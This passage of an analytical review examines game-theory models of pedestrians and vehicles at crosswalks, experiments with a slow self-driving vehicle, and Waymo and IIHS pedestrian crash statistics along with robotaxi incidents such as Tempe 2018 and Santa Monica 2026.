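Behavior at a crosswalk may also change over time. Zhang, in *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions at Semi-Controlled Crosswalks*, recorded 3,400 interactions at crosswalks whose streets changed from one-way to two-way traffic between spring 2017 and spring 2018. Camara and colleagues note that, in earlier work by Fricker and Zhang, drivers slowed or stopped more often in the two-way setting. Model parameters fitted before the change would probably have been out of date a year later.

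*A Study on Pedestrian–Vehicle Conflict at Unsignalized Crosswalks Based on Game Theory* (2022) uses a questionnaire and video of three crosswalks in Beijing's Mentougou district, filmed in March 2019. Of the pedestrians, 12% crossed without pausing, 39% paused once, 33% paused twice and about 15% paused three times or more. About 70% waited between 10 and 30 seconds, and about 70% felt nervous. Most crossed only when the gap in traffic was longer than 5.25 seconds. People who had waited longer were more willing to take a risk.

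The study's game divides waiting into three stages and gives pedestrians and drivers different payoffs in each. The researchers chose the payoffs themselves and solved for mixed strategies, but did not check the solution against the choices they had filmed.

The study also wrongly uses 57%, 75% and 88% as the probabilities of the three stages. These are the chances that a wait lasts less than 20, 33 and 50 seconds, and they add up to 220%. A driver who goes when a pedestrian crosses therefore has an expected payoff of −17.34, although the worst of the three possible payoffs is −9. If the stages were waits of under 20 seconds, 20 to 33 seconds and over 33 seconds, the expected payoff would be about −7.1. The error makes the model's drivers far more willing to yield than its payoffs justify.

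Like the Leeds formula, the solution oddly implies that pedestrians cross less often when yielding becomes more attractive to drivers. The study recommends making yielding more attractive, for safety. In Leeds, however, pedestrians crossed more often at the zebra crossing, where the law requires drivers to give way. The Beijing survey is a useful record of hesitation and impatience, but nobody has tested the equilibrium calculated from it as a prediction.

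### People playing Sequential Chicken

Sequential Chicken, in which both sides choose slow or fast at every step of the approach, has been tested in experiments for longer than any other game of this kind. The experiments began in 2018, when pairs of people played it as a board game. People then played it on foot, first stepping one or two squares at a time and later walking towards each other at whatever pace they liked. Fox, Camara and others used the recorded moves to estimate the crash penalty that best explained them.

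The early estimates were implausible. In the version with squares on the floor, the best fit put the loss from a collision at 30 and the value of one turn's time at 45, which made bumping into somebody less bad than losing a turn. Camara and colleagues concluded that participants saw the task as a game against the other player and were trying to win it.

They then moved to virtual reality, where participants walked towards a road while a car controlled by Sequential Chicken approached at 30 km/h. The car could slow to 15 km/h but never stopped, and the participants did not know that it was autonomous. The first experiment had 11 participants, who crossed ahead of the car in 6 of 55 encounters. The second had nine, who did so in 12 of 130. A third experiment, with six participants, replaced the car with a small delivery vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h, and they crossed ahead of it in 30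 of 88 encounters. Camara and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the vehicle slowed, since they found no sign that its appearance mattered.

In all three experiments, the model fit best with a crash penalty of 330 and a time value of zero. A time value of zero gives no exchange rate between crashes and delay. The fit therefore doesn't support Camara and colleagues' reading that people valued avoiding a crash 330 times as much as saving one 0.02-second step, which would equate a crash with only 6.6 seconds of delay. They also found that the data could hardly distinguish 330 from an unlimited penalty. The result is best read as people letting the car go, with no measurable interest in saving time. To fit their behavior, the model had to treat 32% of the actions in the second experiment and 21% in the third as coin tosses.

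In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Rakshit Soni and Charles Fox returned to testing the game with a physical vehicle, this time one that drove itself. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. Unlike the participants in virtual reality, they knew from printed instructions that the vehicle was self-driving and that, like a human driver, it would change its speed to let them pass or to try to pass first.

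For safety, the vehicle could not exceed 0.2 m/s. To match its speed, participants had to put one foot on every tile, which cut their walking speed to about a third of normal. The vehicle's obstacle-detection software ignored pedestrians, so a passenger held down a switch, ready to release it and cut the power if anyone was in danger. The vehicle chose between slow and fast twice a second, treating a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

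In most of the 5,773 recorded moments, one side was clearly going to arrive first. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of the 572 contested moments. That share doesn't show how often pedestrians win in general, because after each crossing the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. This pushes the result towards an even split.

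The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose in an S-shaped curve as they approached, from about zero at four metres to nearly one. The Sequential Chicken model fitted this curve best when a crash was treated as equal to losing 3 seconds. It did not fit the last metre, where it predicts that a player slows about half the time but nearly all the participants gave way, though few encounters got that far.

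The passenger had to stop the vehicle in 3 of the 540 crossings. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would not have been so aggressive without the safety switch. People who know that a vehicle can't hit them do sometimes push in front of it, which is the behaviour Millard-Ball predicts for a city of cars that always yield.

| Test | Other player | Fitted loss from a crash |
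|---|---|---|
| Squares on the floor (2018) | Another person | 30, against 45 for a turn of time |
| Virtual reality (2021) | A virtual car at up to 30 km/h | 330 or more, against 0 for time |
| Real vehicle (2026) | A self-driving vehicle at up to 0.2 m/s | 3 seconds |

The fitted losses were larger where the danger looked greater. People let a virtual car at 30 km/h go first, but they contested the crossing with another walker and with a vehicle moving much slower than walking pace. Soni and Fox also note that their fitted loss for a crash includes near misses, because the model counts a crash whenever both players are in or next to the same box. None of these numbers measures how bad a pedestrian considers a collision with a real car. A manufacturer that used the 3-second figure in a road car would be relying on how much people mind being nudged at 0.2 m/s.

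### How one theory can fit well and badly

Sequential Chicken is itself a Nash model, since the value of every position comes from an equilibrium of the next move. Its good fit in 2026 does not contradict the poor fit of Nash in 2023, mainly because the two studies used different tests. Soni and Fox varied one number until the model's curve matched the average behaviour of 27 people, and they did not compare it with any other model. A curve that rises as people get closer is easy to match, so a logit model based on distance would probably have matched it too. Kalantari and colleagues compared how well five models described each pair of people separately. On the Leeds street, where the models only had to describe an average, the Nash formula with the original payoffs also appeared to fit well.

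The situations also differed. Soni and Fox kept only the moments in which both sides would arrive together and gave neither side priority, and a mixed equilibrium is at least a natural guess for such a symmetric contest. In the Leeds simulator, one side had priority and the car was often far enough away to settle who would go first, so a formula that assumes both sides are undecided was bound to do badly.

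Even the good fit is weaker evidence of equilibrium play than it looks. The vehicle was programmed to yield just often enough that a pedestrian who minded a crash as much as a 100-second delay would be indifferent between slowing and pressing on. A pedestrian who minded a crash only as much as a 3-second delay would always do better by pressing on. Yet participants slowed at once in 26% of the contested moments and let the vehicle go first in 43%. They were not giving the best response to the vehicle, perhaps because nobody had told them how it was programmed, or because they minded a close pass more than the fitted 3 seconds suggests.

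An experiment could separate these explanations by having half the participants face a vehicle with a crash cost of 100 seconds and the other half one with a crash cost of 3 seconds, without telling them which. If people work out how the vehicle behaves and respond to it, those facing the more careful vehicle should learn within their 20 crossings to stop giving way. If both groups yield at the same distances, the S-shaped curve reflects a habit of keeping clear of moving vehicles, and a planner should not assume that people will adjust to its strategy.

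## Robotaxis on public streets: crash records and single incidents

The self-driving vehicle in Soni and Fox's experiment moved at 0.2 m/s, and a passenger could cut its power at any moment. Robotaxis drive at normal city speeds with nobody at the wheel, and the pedestrians they meet are not volunteers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the most published data of any operator. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than four million miles a week in June.

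### Seven crashes against an expected 93

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance it counted seven pedestrian crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes Waymo's count 93% lower.

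Seven crashes is one every 39 million miles, compared with one every 2.9 million for the human drivers. A count this small is sensitive to chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14. If the benchmark of 93 crashes is right, the true reduction is between 84% and 97%.

This record is far better than those of the simulated planners in the literature. Dang's planner collided in 0.15% of its encounters. If Waymo's cars had met only one contested crossing every 100 miles, they would have had about 2.7 million by now, and a 0.15% rate would have produced roughly 4,000 collisions. Some of those might have been too light to injure anyone, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap.

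Earlier figures look similar. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison after 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the comparison found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

### How the human benchmark was built

Waymo starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary between neighbourhoods, so it gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury figures because, according to a national study, an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

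That last step is the easiest to question, since the national estimate may not hold in San Francisco or for pedestrians. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 93 crashes to about 63, but Waymo's reduction would fall only from 93% to 89%.

Other differences are harder to correct for. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match its cars and the human drivers by time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, whom Waymo can't exclude because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The 93% is therefore relative to all human driving in these cities, which is an easier comparison than attentive driving alone.

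### An independent count

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The reports include many trivial incidents that a human driver would not report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident.

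They kept 22% of the crashes. Of the 39 in which a vehicle from any company touched a pedestrian, they judged six serious enough or possibly serious enough, and only one of the six involved a Waymo with no driver. Here is how their pedestrian figures compare with Waymo's:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Pedestrian crashes | 7 | 1 |
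| Human rate per million miles | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 1.69 |

(The human rate and the interval in the Waymo column are calculated from its counts, treating the benchmark as exact.)

Teoh and colleagues had only one pedestrian crash to analyze, so they can't rule out that Waymos hit pedestrians more often than human drivers do. Their finding for all crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers, is much firmer. They found no reduction in cyclist crashes, with three where human drivers would have had about 2.5. But counts this small can easily mislead, and Waymo's own figures, which cover a longer distance, show 86% fewer cyclist injuries.

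Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers hit pedestrians is four times higher than that of Teoh and colleagues. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, which are likely to have more pedestrians.

Waymo's weighting seems the fairer of the two, but its finding of fewer pedestrian crashes doesn't depend on that weighting. At the lower human rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven is still about 70% fewer, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

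No similar calculation is possible for other companies because they have to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had two pedestrian crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that was a lot. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company but can't show how often any of them crashes.

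### Rear-end crashes and the Denver case

Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is 48% below the human benchmark, although a car that often brakes for people might get hit from behind more often. These collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% in the benchmark, because its rates of other types of crash are even further below the human ones.

In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another driver ran into the back of a driverless Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. If Waymos do brake more for pedestrians, there is no sign that this has made them more likely to be hit from behind than the average car.

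One such crash happened in Denver in August 2026. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian when a human driver hit it from behind, and police cited that driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). According to a CBS report, the empty car stopped suddenly in the middle of the street and set off a chain reaction involving three human-driven vehicles (cited in Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*).

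Both descriptions could be true. Yielding worked, in that nobody reported an injury to the pedestrian. Whether the Waymo could have avoided the crash behind it depends on how hard it braked and how early it could have detected the pedestrian, and neither account includes those figures.

The Denver crash also shows how a crash caused partly by yielding can be missing from pedestrian statistics. Teoh and colleagues count a pedestrian crash only if a vehicle touches a pedestrian, so they would classify this one as front-to-rear. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, such as when a Waymo stops for somebody and the two cars behind it hit each other. That rule matches the way police records count vehicles, but it makes the full harm from a stop harder to measure.

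### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road, away from the crosswalk, and the car had a safety driver at the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, described the last six seconds before the impact in its preliminary report. The car was travelling at 43 mph (19 m/s) when its sensors first detected Herzberg, 115 metres ahead. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, with a different predicted path each time. It determined that the car needed emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 25 metres from her.

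Even then the car didn't brake. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and relied on the safety driver to brake. The software could not alert her. She was looking down until about half a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The stopping-distance formula gives about 33 metres for a car at that speed with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s². The Uber was more than three times that far away when it detected her. Even if the car had started to respond only 25 metres away, hard braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 25 mph.

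The car detected a person in the road and had time to stop, but its predictions kept changing and its computer could not choose a full stop. Uber had left that action to a human, who wasn't watching. Neither a Nash equilibrium nor a security strategy describes what the car did. Uber's stated reason was that braking for false alarms is uncomfortable and can cause crashes behind the car. This is an extreme form of the usual trade-off, because Uber avoided false alarms by also giving up full automatic stops when they were needed.

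### Santa Monica, 2026

An empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and from a school camera.

The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and came out into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb.

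NTSB says she reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance, while Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) cites the local police as reporting no injuries. In its opening document, NHTSA said she ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's own model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both brake at 8 m/s², the human driver only has to start braking a quarter of a second later than the car to produce that difference in impact speed.

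So the detection and braking appear to have worked, but the car's approach speed remains in dispute. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this, because it places an attentive human driver in "this same situation", which presumably means already travelling at 17 mph.

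The Waymo would probably not have hit the girl if it had been going 2 mph slower. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop completely from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that saw her from the same spot at 15 mph would have stopped short of her. She had also run almost all the way across the front of the car, since she came from its left and it hit her near its right headlight, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her even without a full stop.

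A 15 mph limit on this street ended about 12 metres before the crash site. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds about 1.8 seconds per 100 metres. That delay seems worthwhile outside a school at drop-off time, though it is easier to say so knowing that a child ran out there. A planner has to choose a speed for every row of standing cars, and the worst-case rules that Graubohm and colleagues calculated would slow it to walking pace or less beside many of them.

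NTSB had not determined the cause as of September 2026.

### Moving again after a stop

In the crossing game, the encounter ends when the car stops, but a real car must then decide when to set off again. Several of the best-documented problems with robotaxis come from that decision.

On Friday 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street with her father in the Noe Valley neighbourhood of San Francisco. The father says a Waymo had been waiting at a stop sign and began moving into the intersection just as she stumbled. He pushed her stroller in front of the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes he narrowly saved her. Waymo told reporters its sensors had detected them both and the car had already stopped before he moved the stroller.

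The accounts agree that the car stopped and hit nobody, so by crash counts this encounter is a success. They disagree about the order of events within a second or two, which recordings from the car could probably settle. According to Maxwell, the father noticed the car signaling that it was yielding to pedestrians but didn't wait to see whether it would.

That is reasonable behaviour, because he couldn't see what the planner would do, and his daughter could have died if he had trusted it wrongly. When a car sets off while people are still in the crosswalk, they have reason to think it won't yield, even if it is going to, and a light on the roof does little to outweigh that. Waymo said it is still working on how its cars communicate their movements to people outside them.

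Failures around school buses have been more regular. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing to or from it. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 over a defect that could make its cars pass such buses "after initially slowing or stopping". Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

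The reported defect is that cars stop for a school bus and then pass it, as though the reason to wait no longer applied. A car facing an ordinary pedestrian who stands still needs some rule for setting off again, or neither will move. Beside a school bus, the law requires the car to keep waiting even if nobody appears to be crossing. The investigation will have to determine whether the cars misread the buses or applied the wrong rule.

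Cruise's worst crash, in October 2023, was also made worse by what the car did after an impact. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and then dragged her. Any driver might have hit her, but the robotaxi would not have dragged her if it had stayed still after the impact. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month.

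### Crash rates and strategies

Robotaxi companies don't publish their planners' payoffs, and a crash rate doesn't reveal them. The rate at which a car hits pedestrians is a product of quantities that nobody outside the company can see separately:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × share of people who step out × share of those whom the car hits.

Two fleets can have the same collision rate while playing different strategies. Suppose one fleet slows for everybody near the kerb, which is close to the security strategy. People learn to trust it and step out in one encounter in five, and it hits one in a million of those who do. A second fleet keeps its speed, which is close to the equilibrium in which the car goes and the pedestrian waits. People therefore step out in only one encounter in 500, but it hits one in 10,000 of those who do. Both fleets have one collision in five million encounters,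 but they differ in how long everyone waits and how fast the car is going when it hits someone.

Crash records are a poor place to look for the exploitation that Millard-Ball predicted. Somebody who steps out in front of a Waymo, makes it brake and walks on has caused a delay but no crash, so the company has nothing to report to NHTSA. If people in San Francisco did this twice as often and the cars stopped every time, Waymo's injury figures would not change.

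A change in how assertively the cars drive would be almost as hard to detect in crash records. Waymo pools all its software versions in the published comparison because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. It approves each new version separately, using simulations and other tests. At the average rate so far, its cars would have one or two pedestrian injury crashes in three months, during which they drive about 50 million miles.

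If a software update made the cars keep going more often instead of stopping, the injury rate might double. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change from injuries alone, Waymo would need about 440 million miles with the new software, even if it knew the old rate exactly. At four million miles a week, that would take about two years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then. The doubled rate would still be far below the human benchmark, so the headline comparison would barely change.

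Near misses and hard braking would reveal a change sooner, and the companies' own sensors record both. People outside the companies could film a busy crossing in San Francisco, as Zhang and Fricker did at Purdue, to measure how often Waymos give way, how long they wait, and whether people step out in front of them more readily than in front of human drivers.
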